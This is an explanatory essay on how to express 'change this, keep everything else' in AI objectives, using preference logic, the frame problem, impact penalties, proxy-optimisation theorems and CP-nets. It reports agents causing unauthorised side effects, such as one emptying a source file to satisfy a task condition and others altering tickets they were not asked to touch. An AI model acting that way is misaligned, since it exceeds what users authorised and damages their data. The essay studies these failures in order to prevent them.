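# Expressing "change this, keep everything else" in AI objectives

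## What the request asks for

People who set objectives for AI systems often want one thing to change and everything else to stay the same. Users of a chat assistant ask for shorter answers. They don't add that the assistant should still sound competent and admit when it is unsure, because it doesn't occur to them that those things could change. Somebody then has to translate the request into something a computer can work with, such as a line of instructions, a score to train on, or a rule about what the system may touch. Whatever the users left unsaid is lost unless the translation includes it. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, has developed several ways to include it.

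The example throughout is the assistant with the long answers. An attribute is any feature that can take different values. Four attributes describe this assistant: the length of its answers, how expert they sound, whether it discloses uncertainty, and how often it refuses a request. Length is the target change, and the users want the other three to stay the same.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into a version of this in April 2026. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy, so engineers added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The line capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100, "unless the task requires more detail". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several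 weeks of internal testing found no regressions, and the line shipped on April 16. Engineers investigating user complaints then removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in coding quality, which isn't one of the four attributes above. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

The listed attributes also change. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told three language models to be concise and had a judge model compare each answer with the same model's ordinary one. The judge rated the concise answer as more expert only 25.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The nearest evidence on disclosure comes from *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, in which Han (2026) trained a model to write short, plain answers. Median length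 fell from roughly 1,480 characters to 152. Unprompted risk warnings in investment guidance fell by about 22 percentage points, though the training objective didn't mention warnings, and Han could reproduce most of that loss in the original model by assigning it shorter lengths. Han can't confirm which version of the model produced which set of investment answers, so the figure is somewhat uncertain. *Phare* (2025), a safety test of 17 models, found 11 of them significantly sensitive to instructions to be concise, with resistance to misinformation dropping by up to 20%. None of these results concerns refusals.

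The same request can change the targeted property by different amounts in different models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an identical instruction to be brief shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' answers by 15%.

### Changing the world and changing the model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the best-known statement of the problem. It describes a robot whose job is to move a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and nobody can list in advance everything it might damage.

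Software agents now do this with files and calendars. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to append one file to another, using a script that would not append the same material again if run twice. The agent met that condition by emptying the source file. Across the benchmark, leading agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without causing the specific harm tested for. The 37% figure doesn't carry over to ordinary work, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which some weaker model had already caused the harm.

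*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a less lopsided picture, based on 11 models and 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Each task has a goal condition and a separate set of changes the user has authorised. For example, an agent that answers a customer's email about an outage and also comments on the linked internal ticket has met the goal but made an unauthorised change. Agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question before acting. Without those tasks, the share among runs that met the goal falls to 4.1%.

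In all of these cases, the agent stays the same while part of the world changes, whether the room, the files or the calendar. With the request for shorter answers, a developer changes the agent itself, and the change must not break the model's other habits, such as expressing uncertainty.

The two settings need different tools. A developer can keep the old assistant and compare both versions on the same thousand prompts, but nobody can rerun an afternoon in an office to see how the room would have looked without the robot. The robot's vase is a separate object that it can usually go around, whereas a model's tone and caution come from the same network that sets the length of its answers, so changing the length may unavoidably change them too. The settings also overlap, as in Claude Code, where an edit to how the model talks affected the programs it wrote.

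### The working vocabulary

An *outcome* is a full description of everything being tracked after a change. Here it describes how a whole version of the assistant behaves over some set of prompts, because a refusal rate is only defined over many requests. Suppose the present version averages 300 words per answer, readers find 80% of its answers expert, it discloses uncertainty in 60% of the cases where it should, and it refuses 2% of requests. Its outcome is then (300, 80, 60, 2), and the users are asking for something like (150, 80, 60, 2).

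A *preference order* ranks outcomes from worse to better, though it may leave some pairs unranked. The users' request settles one comparison: (150, 80, 60, 2) ranks above (300, 80, 60, 2). A preference like this, between outcomes that are equal in all other attributes, is called a *ceteris paribus* preference. The request doesn't settle whether (150, 70, 60, 2) also ranks above (300, 80, 60, 2), that is, whether the users would give up ten points of expert tone to halve the length, and they probably haven't thought about it.

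A *utility function* u assigns a number to every outcome, so that u(x) > u(y) whenever the user prefers x to y. Because any two numbers can be compared, u ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs that trade length against tone in ways on which the user never expressed a view.

A *reward function* gives the score that training or planning uses, and it usually scores something smaller than an outcome. The robot's reward function scores a situation and a movement. The assistant's might score one answer, and "minus the number of words" is technically a valid reward function. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick what to do. The assistant's policy is the probability of each possible answer given a prompt, written π(answer | prompt). Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with high expected reward, so the developer writes the reward and gets back a policy, and the outcome follows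 from how that policy behaves on real prompts.

A *baseline* is the state that change is measured against. For a new assistant, the natural baseline is the old assistant's behaviour on the same prompts. The robot has at least two possible baselines, the room as it was at the start and the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. These differ as soon as anybody else walks in.

A *side effect* is any change outside the target change, whether or not anyone minds it. Usage varies. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, so the term includes the user's disapproval. The wider sense is more convenient because a developer can look for changes first and then ask who minds them. If the shorter assistant drops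 a closing summary that nobody read or a warning about drug interactions, either omission is a side effect.

### How an optimiser spends the rest

If the whole reward is "minus the number of words", the outcomes (150, 80, 60, 2) and (150, 20, 5, 30) tie, even though the second describes an assistant that sounds clueless, hides its doubts and turns away nearly a third of requests. An outcome of (149, 20, 5, 30) even beats (150, 80, 60, 2). Amodei and colleagues made the general point that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others, and that an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage.

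A robot that is indifferent to vases will still leave them standing if they are out of its way. Indifference causes damage only when preserving the other attributes makes the target harder to reach, as when a vase stands on the shortest path, or when the target is brevity and a careful caveat takes up thirty words.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective omits some of what the user cares about. The world has L attributes, each with a minimum value, and the user's utility rises with every one of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete. The machine is given a proxy utility function that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. Theorem 1 states that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing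 from the proxy is at its minimum in that state.

To prove this, suppose the process has settled while some unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free some room under the constraint, which the machine could use to raise an attribute that counts toward the proxy score. The score would then go up, so the process had not settled.

Their worked example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The user's utility is the sum of the four. None can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 5 on each, giving a utility of 20. If it then maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, it ends at about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two. The sum it maximises rises from 10 to about 14.1, while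 the user's utility falls from 20 to about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that Theorem 1 alone doesn't establish that the user ends up worse off. A further theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy pushes utility below any given level. Roughly, gains in other attributes must be unable to make up for an attribute that falls without limit, and the floors must be low enough to let it fall that far.

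The theorem fits the assistant fairly well for tone and disclosure. Words are the scarce resource, explanation and hedging use them, and a reward for brevity encourages the model to cut both. Refusals don't fit the pattern because they are short. "I can't help with that" is five words, so a reward based on length alone encourages the model to refuse more, and an empty answer would score best. A sensible developer would therefore add some measure of answer quality to the reward, but this helps only with the attributes that the measure covers. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried through to the end, whereas real training stops well short of that. It therefore indicates the direction of the pressure on an assistant, not where a given assistant will end up.

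Optimisation doesn't explain the results from prompting, because Cho and colleagues only added the word "concise" to a prompt, and perceived expertise still fell. The more likely cause is entanglement, in which changing one learned attribute tends to change others, and a more complete request may not prevent it. When Cho and colleagues asked the model Llama 3 to be both concise and expert, its answers beat the neutral ones on expertise 71% of the time, up from 28% with "concise" alone. But their win rate on conciseness fell from 81% to 48%, so they were no longer noticeably more concise than the neutral answers.

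### What the user meant

Human workers often get incomplete instructions and mostly cope. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) return to the example of the box and the vase, but replace the robot with a person whose contract pays per box and doesn't mention vases. The person walks around the vase. In their account, law and custom add implied terms to the contract, so someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or a good reputation, or simply feel ashamed.

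Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that giving the robot the missing term, "don't break the vase", won't solve the problem either. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients need urgently, in a place where nobody cares about a vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. The instruction leaves out different things in different circumstances, and a person works out what they are by predicting what other people would condemn.

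The same goes for "shorter". A nurse who asks for shorter answers about dosage wants to keep the warnings. A programmer who has read the same disclaimer forty times may have meant "shorter" as a request to remove it. No assistant can literally change nothing else, because cutting an answer from 300 words to 150 means losing some content. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' terms, some side effects are unavoidable, and the remaining decision is how much of the target to give up to reduce them.

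Developers now write the general instruction in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, tells a model acting on someone's behalf to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and to tailor its actions narrowly to the objective. Its examples of side effects range from deleting a user's files to generating text, which uses time and money. By that standard every action has side effects, so the rule can only mean keeping them as few as the job allows. The model has to judge which ones matter unless the user has specified them.

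Three approaches try to be more exact. Preference formalisms write the request as explicit statements about which outcomes are better when other things are equal. The best known is the CP-net, a graph of attributes with a table of preferences for each. Impact penalties reduce the reward in proportion to how far the agent departs from a baseline, so nobody has to list everything it should leave alone. Attribute models learn properties such as "length" or "expert tone" from examples, and a developer then adjusts one while trying to keep the others constant. Each approach needs to express what the user meant, including what the user would have mentioned only if asked.

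## Deciding what counts as "everything else"

All three approaches need a definition of "everything else". Philosophers and logicians have argued for decades about how to define it, usually under the Latin name *ceteris paribus*. In *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, Hansson (2001) recalls telling his wife, as they discussed which table to buy for the living room, that a round one is better than a square one. He meant that a round table is better than a square table that doesn't differ significantly from it in height, wood, finish, price and so on, not that every round table is better than every square one.

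His wife presumably understood the remark, but a developer who has to turn a similar one into an objective must choose among at least four readings.

### Four readings

The strictest reading is "all else equal". Georg Henrik von Wright, who published one of the first logics of preference in 1963, captured it in a rule known as amplification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) gives the rule in roughly this form, where p > q means that p is better than q, and r is any basic statement that occurs in neither:

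p > q if and only if (p and r) > (q and r), and also (p and not r) > (q and not r)

Someone who prefers p to q must therefore prefer p whether r is true of both outcomes or false of both. This holds for every such r, and each one doubles the number of comparisons. For the assistant, let p be "answers are short" and q be "answers are long", and let the other statements be "sounds expert", "discloses uncertainty" and "rarely refuses". The preference for short answers then covers eight comparisons. In one of them, both versions of the assistant sound inexpert, don't disclose uncertainty and refuse often, and the users must still prefer the version with short answers.

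Many later logics omit the rule because it fails under substitution. If p replaces r, for instance, the second comparison involves an outcome in which p is both true and false. The "other things" therefore have to be logically separate from the thing that changes.

van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, illustrate the rule with a person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella. The same person may still prefer an umbrella with boots to a raincoat without boots. That doesn't contradict the first preference, because the boots differ between the two outcomes and the rule excludes the pair.

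Van Benthem and colleagues contrast "all else equal" with "all else normal". Suppose a person prefers red wine to white, except with fish. On the "normal" reading, the preference holds under normal conditions, and it remains open what the person prefers with fish. On the "equal" reading, the person has no such preference, because it would have to hold with fish too. Van Benthem and colleagues add that the list of normal conditions can't be derived from logic, so whoever builds the model has to write it. Users who ask for shorter answers may well mean "all else normal". They have everyday questions in mind and don't think to exempt a question about a drug dose.

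Another option is to leave everything untouched except what the change itself causes. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, this is an intervention, which sets a variable directly, cuts it off from its usual causes and lets its effects follow. When a developer makes an assistant's answers shorter and they sound less expert, this option allows the change in tone if short answers have no room for explanation. It doesn't allow the change if it came from training the assistant on messages from curt people, since the developer could have avoided it by shortening the answers another way.

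Finally, the developer can look for the possible state with short answers that is closest to the present one. Philosophers developed this idea for counterfactuals, sentences about what would have happened if something had been different. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, mention a version for preferences. Under their main definition, two outcomes count as equal apart from a statement p only if they agree on every basic statement that has no bearing on whether p is true. The variant instead ranks outcomes by similarity and keeps the changes as small as possible.

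The table applies the four readings to the assistant. The numbers in brackets again stand for length, expert tone, disclosure and refusals. The current version is (300, 80, 60, 2).

| Reading | What the request for shorter answers means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All else equal | (150, 80, 60, 2) is better than (300, 80, 60, 2), and the same goes for any other fixed values of the last three numbers | Whether (150, 70, 60, 2) is better than the present version |
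| All else normal | Shorter is better for ordinary questions | What to do about unusual ones, such as a question about a drug dose |
| All else untouched except what the change causes | (150, 70, 60, 2) complies, if brevity itself costs ten points of expert tone | Whether the users would accept that loss |
| Closest possible state | Of all the versions that average 150 words, choose the one most like the present version | Whether ten points of tone are a bigger change than ten points of disclosure |

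The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes another reading, common in science, in which all other factors are absent. That reading doesn't suit an assistant, whose responses always have some tone.

### Preferring a change and keeping the rest

None of von Wright's eight comparisons implies that the users want to keep the expert tone. Each of them compares a short version with a long version that has the same tone. Wanting to keep the tone means preferring 80% to other values at a given length, and that compares two versions with different tones. Write a for the length, b for everything else and b₀ for everything else as it is now. The two preferences are then:

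- Ceteris paribus: (150, b) is better than (300, b), for every b.
- Status quo: (a, b₀) is better than (a, b), for every a and every b other than b₀.

Neither implies the other. The first compares only outcomes with the same b, so chaining these comparisons never leads to a different b. The second compares only outcomes with the same a.

Two users can both prefer shorter answers, all else equal, but disagree about a change in tone. One might score a version by its expert percentage minus its word count. The other might start from zero and subtract both the word count and the number of points by which the expert percentage is above or below 80. If the developer delivers 150 words and an expert score of 95%, the first user is delighted, but the second would rather have kept the old tone. A developer who had recorded only the ceteris paribus preference couldn't have told the two users apart.

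Everyday statements of preference do not distinguish between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of preferring a dog to a cat. For someone who already has a cat, this may mean that having both is better than having just the cat. For someone who has a dog, it may mean that having just the dog is better than having both.

Von Wright dealt with this by considering each possible starting point. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat and has both would rather lose the cat. With only a dog, they would rather leave things as they are; with only a cat, they would rather swap; and with neither, they would rather get a dog. The same preference thus favours staying put from one starting point and changing from another, because it ranks outcomes regardless of which one the person is already in.

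A request to keep everything else includes a preference for the status quo, which a ceteris paribus preference lacks. Suppose a developer's first attempt shortens answers to 150 words but also cuts disclosure from 60% to 30%. The ceteris paribus preference still ranks short answers above long ones at 30% disclosure, but only the status quo preference gives a reason to return to 60%.

Taken literally, though, the status quo preference is probably too strong. Few users would complain if the shorter answers also sounded more expert. Most want protection against losses, so "no worse than now" describes their preference better than "the same as now", but it only works for attributes where users agree which direction is better. They disagree about refusals, since some think the assistant refuses too much and others too little. "Now" is also ambiguous when the world changes by itself, so designers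 of impact penalties have to choose a baseline.

### Consequences that come with the change

"Everything else" can't include every other property of an answer, because changing one property can force others to change. Cutting an answer from 300 words to 150, for example, means it takes less time to read, costs less to generate, and has fewer or shorter sentences.

AI researchers met this difficulty when they first tried to describe actions in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the *frame problem*, which is that a description of what an action changes doesn't imply that anything else stays the same. For example, "the robot moved the box to the corner" doesn't imply that the walls stayed the same colour. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might have to write close to 100,000 additional statements to specify what each action leaves unchanged. The usual solution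 is a rule of inertia, under which a fact persists unless the description implies that it changes.

Inertia leads to the *ramification problem*, which concerns indirect effects. If a cup stands on the box, moving the box also moves the cup, but a program that applies inertia to each fact separately concludes that the cup has stayed where it was. To prevent this, somebody has to specify that the cup's position depends on the box's, and do the same for every other dependence that matters.

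Inertia, the assumption that things stay the same unless an action changes them, suits a room better than a language model. Walls tend to keep their colour while a robot moves boxes, but changing the length of a model's answers may also change their expert tone, because the same network produces both.

An example from philosophy shows what happens when people hold too little or too much fixed. *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning* (Girard and Triplett, 2016) discusses a case in which President Nixon has a button that launches a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. Everyone in the debate agrees that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. On David Lewis's theory, a sentence like this is true if the consequence holds in whichever possible world where Nixon presses the button is most similar to ours. Kit Fine objected that a world in which a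 tiny miracle stops the launch is far more similar to ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's theory would make the sentence false.

Lewis replied by ranking kinds of similarity. He gave great weight to a perfect match with our world over a large stretch of space and time, and little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters people care about. He conceded that this priority isn't intuitively obvious.

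The "closest possible state" reading of the users' request has the same weakness. Suppose the developer measures closeness by the number of prompts that still get exactly the same answer. Then the closest way to halve the average length is to delete the longest answers entirely and leave the rest unchanged. Nobody who asked for shorter answers wanted this, but it counts as closest because at least half the prompts keep their old answer, whereas shortening every answer would change all of them.

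Girard and Triplett keep the similarity ranking and add a list of facts to hold fixed. Putting "no miracle stops the launch" on the list rules out the worlds with miracles, and the sentence about Nixon becomes true. They then try von Wright's policy of fixing every fact that the sentence doesn't mention, which adds "no missile launches" to the list. This leaves no world in which Nixon presses the button, no miracle occurs and the missile stays where it is. The sentence is still true, but only because there are no worlds left to check it against, and "there would have been no holocaust" is true for the same reason.

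A developer can make the same mistake by asking for answers half as long with the same number of sentences and the same number of words per sentence. No version of the assistant can meet all three requirements, so the specification can't be used to tell good versions from bad ones. The list of things to keep has to leave out whatever the change necessarily alters. The users should decide whether it also leaves out things the change only tends to alter, such as tone.

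### How the choice of attributes changes the answer

Even when people agree on how to read "everything else equal", what it covers depends on the attributes someone chose to describe the outcomes. The clearest example is from research on planning programs. These programs traditionally worked towards goals, which are conditions that are either met or not, such as "the monkey has bananas". Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, point out that a monkey with bananas isn't always better off than one without, since it might slip on a peel. They therefore define a goal as a condition that is better met than unmet, other things being equal (*ceteris paribus*).

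Their definition starts with a framing, which assigns each outcome a unique list of attribute values. One attribute records whether the proposition γ is true, and b stands for the values of all the others. Then γ is a goal in that framing if (γ, b) is at least as good as (not γ, b) for every b for which both outcomes exist. It is a strict goal if it is a goal and "not γ" isn't. The rest of the argument depends on the condition that both outcomes exist.

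Suppose a person likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes wearing one otherwise. The person also prefers to stay out of the rain and prefers the dog not to have fleas. If the attributes are wearing the raincoat, being out in the rain and the dog being free of fleas, then staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Wearing the raincoat isn't a goal, because it makes things worse when the person isn't in the rain. Not wearing it isn't a goal either, because the person prefers to wear it in the rain.

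Wellman and Doyle then describe the same outcomes with p, r and two odd-looking attributes, "raincoat on and not in the rain" and "raincoat off and not in the rain". Ignoring the dog, which plays no part here, the four outcomes look like this:

| Outcome | Raincoat on | Raincoat on and not in the rain | Raincoat off and not in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat, in the rain | yes | no | no |
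| No raincoat, in the rain | no | no | no |
| Raincoat, not in the rain | yes | yes | no |
| No raincoat, not in the rain | no | no | yes |

To test whether wearing the raincoat is a goal, we compare rows that differ in the first attribute and agree in the other two. Only the top two rows qualify, and both are in the rain, where the person prefers the raincoat, so wearing it is a goal in this framing. If "in the rain" replaced "not in the rain" in the two odd attributes, the only qualifying pair would be the two rows not in the rain, and *not* wearing the raincoat would be a goal, even though the person's preferences are the same.

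Proposition 2 generalises the trick. Suppose that in some framing neither γ nor its negation is a strict goal. Then either γ makes no difference to preference in any framing, or γ is a strict goal in one framing and its negation is a strict goal in another. Wellman and Doyle also show that these framings needn't contain redundant attributes, ones that the others completely determine, so a redundancy check won't detect them.

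This could happen by accident. Suppose users like short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones. A developer's evaluation records whether each answer is short, and labels short answers to hard questions "truncated" and long answers to hard questions "thorough". The developer then compares short and long answers with both labels held constant. Changing the length of an answer to a hard question changes its labels, so only easy questions remain in the comparison, and users appear to always prefer short answers.

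The choice of what to hold constant matters for ordinary attributes too. Suppose answers currently average 300 words and four caveats, and a developer wants to halve their length. Holding the number of caveats constant means aiming for 150 words and four caveats, while holding caveats per hundred words constant means aiming for 150 words and two. Combined with length, either measure can describe the same outcomes, but users may well prefer the shorter answer if it keeps all four caveats and the longer one if shortening removes two.

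This example also counts against Wellman and Doyle's claim that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in all framings. They call a framing exact if every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome. Length combines freely with either the number of caveats or the rate, so both framings are exact, yet a goal in one is not a goal in the other. Their Proposition 1 supports a narrower claim. If a new framing only describes the rest in finer detail than the old one, every goal in the old framing remains a goal, because finer detail can only remove pairs from the comparison.

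Wellman and Doyle suggest three remedies. First, the person can build the qualification into the goal, which becomes "wearing a raincoat or not in the rain". For the assistant, this would be "no long answers to easy questions". Second, the person can look for a more fundamental attribute that explains why the raincoat was desirable, such as "I am dry". The assistant's equivalent is "readers find what they need quickly". Third, the person can make the goal conditional, so that wearing a raincoat is a goal among the outcomes in which it rains. For the assistant, this becomes "given an easy question, shorter is better". The second remedy is the most attractive and the hardest to measure, since a developer can count words far more easily than find out whether readers got what they needed. Conditional goals are easier to write down, and CP-nets consist of conditional statements of this kind.

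A well-framed goal still may not be worth pursuing. Wellman and Doyle note that achieving a goal doesn't necessarily raise expected utility, because it can have bad consequences through its links to other attributes. For example, users may prefer a concise answer to a long one that sounds equally expert. But if making the assistant concise also makes it sound less expert, as it did in Cho and colleagues' tests, those users may end up worse off.

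### Attributes that never vary separately

Sometimes no sensible framing contains the pairs that a ceteris paribus preference needs. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, imagine a world with five kinds of people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat, so people are short exactly when they are fat. Someone specifies that taller is better than shorter and thinner is better than fatter.

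These two statements rank some of the first four kinds. For example, tall and thin is at least as good as tall and trim, because the height is the same. But the statements don't rank "short and fat" against anything, even though it comes last on both scales. Every other kind differs from it in both height and weight, so no comparison with it holds either one equal.

The same could happen with the assistant. Suppose a developer can build versions that average 150 or 300 words and refuse 1% or 2% of requests, in any combination, plus one version that averages 600 words and refuses 10%. Users want shorter answers and fewer refusals. The last version is plainly the worst, but "shorter is better, all else equal" and "fewer refusals are better, all else equal" don't rank it below any of the others, even when combined.

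Doyle and Wellman solve this by allowing enough individuals, "real or fictitious", to connect the rankings. If the developer adds an imaginary version with 600 words and 2% refusals, the existing version with 300 words and 2% refusals ranks above it on length, and the imaginary version ranks above the worst version on refusals. The existing version therefore ranks above the worst one. The drawback is that the preferences now have to cover assistants that nobody can build, and users may have no settled view of them.

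Measurement creates a milder form of the problem. Two real versions of an assistant almost never have the same expert percentage, so requiring equality would leave almost nothing to compare. Hansson's phrase about tables that don't "differ significantly" allows small differences. Doyle and Wellman's definition allows them too, by replacing equality with an equivalence relation that can vary with the comparison. An equivalence relation has to be transitive, which means that if x counts as the same as y, and y as the same as z, then x counts as the same as z. "Within one point" isn't transitive, since 80 is within a point of 81, and 81 of 82, but 80 isn't within a point of 82. Fixed bands are transitive, but they treat 79.9 and 80.1 as different if a boundary falls between them.

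Small differences also accumulate. The encyclopedia entry on preferences describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but anyone can tell the first from the last. Similarly, a developer might shorten the answers a little every month and check only that the tone hasn't noticeably changed since the previous month. Most of the original tone could disappear in a few years even though every check passed. Comparing each new version with the original would catch the decline.

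### Attributes that nobody listed

All of this assumes that someone has listed the attributes. Hansson defends using a limited list in his 1996 paper *What is ceteris paribus preference?* He replaces possible worlds, which specify everything, with alternatives that specify only what is relevant in the context. Two alternatives for the living room could specify the table's height and price and omit the carpenter's birthday without making the comparison worse.

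Omissions from the list matter more when a machine acts on it. The economist Alfred Marshall wrote in 1890 of other forces that "for the time we ignore their activity", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ceteris paribus laws. Ignoring the price of tea while studying the price of coffee doesn't change the price of tea, but an optimiser that ignores expert tone while shortening answers may well change the tone.

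Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, under several assumptions, that attributes missing from the objective end at their minimum if the optimisation settles. The attributes must compete with each other, and utility and the constraint must both change continuously. The machine must move only through possible states and eventually get its proxy score as high as the constraint allows. They assume nothing else about how the machine works, so the result doesn't depend on a particular algorithm.

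Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for the user to end up badly off. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level is compact. Compact here means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction without the state becoming impossible or falling below that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. They also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for some incomplete proxy.

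It can fail in a simple case. Suppose two attributes can't sum to more than 10, and the user cares only about the sum. A machine that maximises the first attribute can drive the second down indefinitely, and the sum stays at 10 as long as the machine uses all the room this frees. Leaving the second attribute out of the objective doesn't harm the user, because one attribute always makes up for the other at the same rate. Users of an assistant are unlikely to trade one attribute for another at a constant rate. They would welcome losing the first hundred words of padding, but wouldn't give up the last warning about a drug dose to save a few more words.

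An objective can also mention everything and still be slightly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, however small, some proxy is catastrophic. The proof constructs a proxy that disagrees with the true values only in a very small region around the worst possible state. According to the paper, this construction isn't particularly natural, and the most natural proxies that meet a strong standard will probably be well aligned. The theorem shows that a developer can't rule out catastrophe from close average agreement alone, but it doesn't estimate how often a close match is catastrophic.

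Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse the literal version of "keep everything else", in which the machine must hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. The proxy is then the user's utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at those values, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for the user. In their recommendation example, the user's utility is the sum of four attributes, and the squares of those attributes can sum to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue at 7, engagement at 1, and diversity and well-being at 5 each, for a utility of 18. If it maximises revenue plus engagement and may change the other two, utility falls to about 14.1. Maximising the same sum while holding the other two at 5 brings all four attributes to 5 and raises utility to 20.

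Holding everything else fixed can also rule out trades that the user would welcome. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a utility of 16. With diversity and well-being fixed, the system can't raise revenue plus engagement. If it could lower them, it could bring all four attributes to 5, for a utility of 20.

The restriction also requires the machine to hold constant attributes that nobody has named, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to implement robustly. For a designer who can list only a few attributes, they make the more modest suggestion of listing those that currently yield the most utility for the space they take up. In the recommendation example, these are the attributes with the lowest current values. With such a list, any sufficiently small improvement in the listed attributes also benefits the user, provided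 the machine changes omitted attributes only when doing so benefits the listed ones. This holds only near the starting state, so someone has to revise the list as the attributes change.

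## Writing the request as conditional preference statements

Once a developer has a list of attributes, the users' preferences have to be recorded. Ranking every outcome is practical only for the shortest lists. With two values per attribute, four attributes give 16 outcomes, ten give 1,024, and thirty give over a billion. Users can instead say which value of each attribute they prefer, other things being equal, and whether that preference depends on any other attribute. A CP-net (conditional preference network) stores these answers.

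### From soup and wine to a ranking

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, explain the construction with a dinner. (The work first appeared in 2004.) The dinner has two attributes, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine, and wants white wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup. Building the net takes three steps:

1. For each attribute, ask which other attributes affect the preference between its values. These are its *parents*. Soup has no parents, and wine has one, which is soup.
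2. Draw an arrow from each parent to the attribute it affects. Here a single arrow runs from soup to wine.
3. For each attribute, write a *preference table* that orders its values once for every combination of its parents' values. The table for soup has one line, "fish over vegetable". The table for wine has two, "given fish soup, white over red" and "given vegetable soup, red over white".

Each line compares only dinners that differ in the one attribute it ranks. "Fish over vegetable" puts fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with red wine, and does the same for the two dinners with white wine. By itself, it doesn't compare fish soup with red wine to vegetable soup with white wine.

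A ranking of the four dinners *satisfies* the net if it agrees with every line of every table. In this case only one ranking does:

fish soup and white wine > fish soup and red wine > vegetable soup and red wine > vegetable soup and white wine

Each ">" comes from one line in the tables, and the remaining comparisons follow by chaining.

Usually more than one ranking satisfies a net. Boutilier and colleagues extend the dinner example with a main course. The diner prefers meat to fish, and now wants fish soup if the main course is meat but vegetable soup if it is fish. Two rankings of the eight possible dinners satisfy this larger net. They differ only in whether meat with vegetable soup and white wine ranks above or below fish with vegetable soup and red wine. The meat dinner has the wrong soup for the main course and the wrong wine for the soup, while the fish dinner violates only the preference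 for meat.

One outcome *dominates* another if it ranks higher in every ranking that satisfies the net. If those rankings order a pair differently, neither outcome dominates, and the pair is unranked. Boutilier and colleagues also give a more practical definition based on *improving flips*. An improving flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. If the arrows form no loops, at least one ranking satisfies the net, and one outcome dominates another exactly when a series of improving flips leads from the worse to the better. Finding such a series can take a lot of computation.

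### A net for the assistant

Suppose the developer interviews the users of the assistant and writes down these preferences:

| Attribute | Parent | Preference table |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | 150 words over 300 |
| Expert tone | none | 80% over 70% |
| Disclosure | length | With 150 words, 90% over 60%; with 300 words, 60% over 90% |
| Refusals | none | 2% over 5% |

Readers want the assistant to mention its doubts more often in short answers, which leave out the reasoning. A long answer contains enough reasoning for readers to judge it themselves, and they find frequent warnings tedious.

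As with soup and wine, length and disclosure together form a ladder with four rungs. From top to bottom, the rungs are 150 words with 90% disclosure, 150 with 60%, 300 with 60%, and 300 with 90%. Tone and refusal rate are separate ladders with two rungs each. One version of the assistant dominates another if it is at least as high on all three ladders and higher on at least one.

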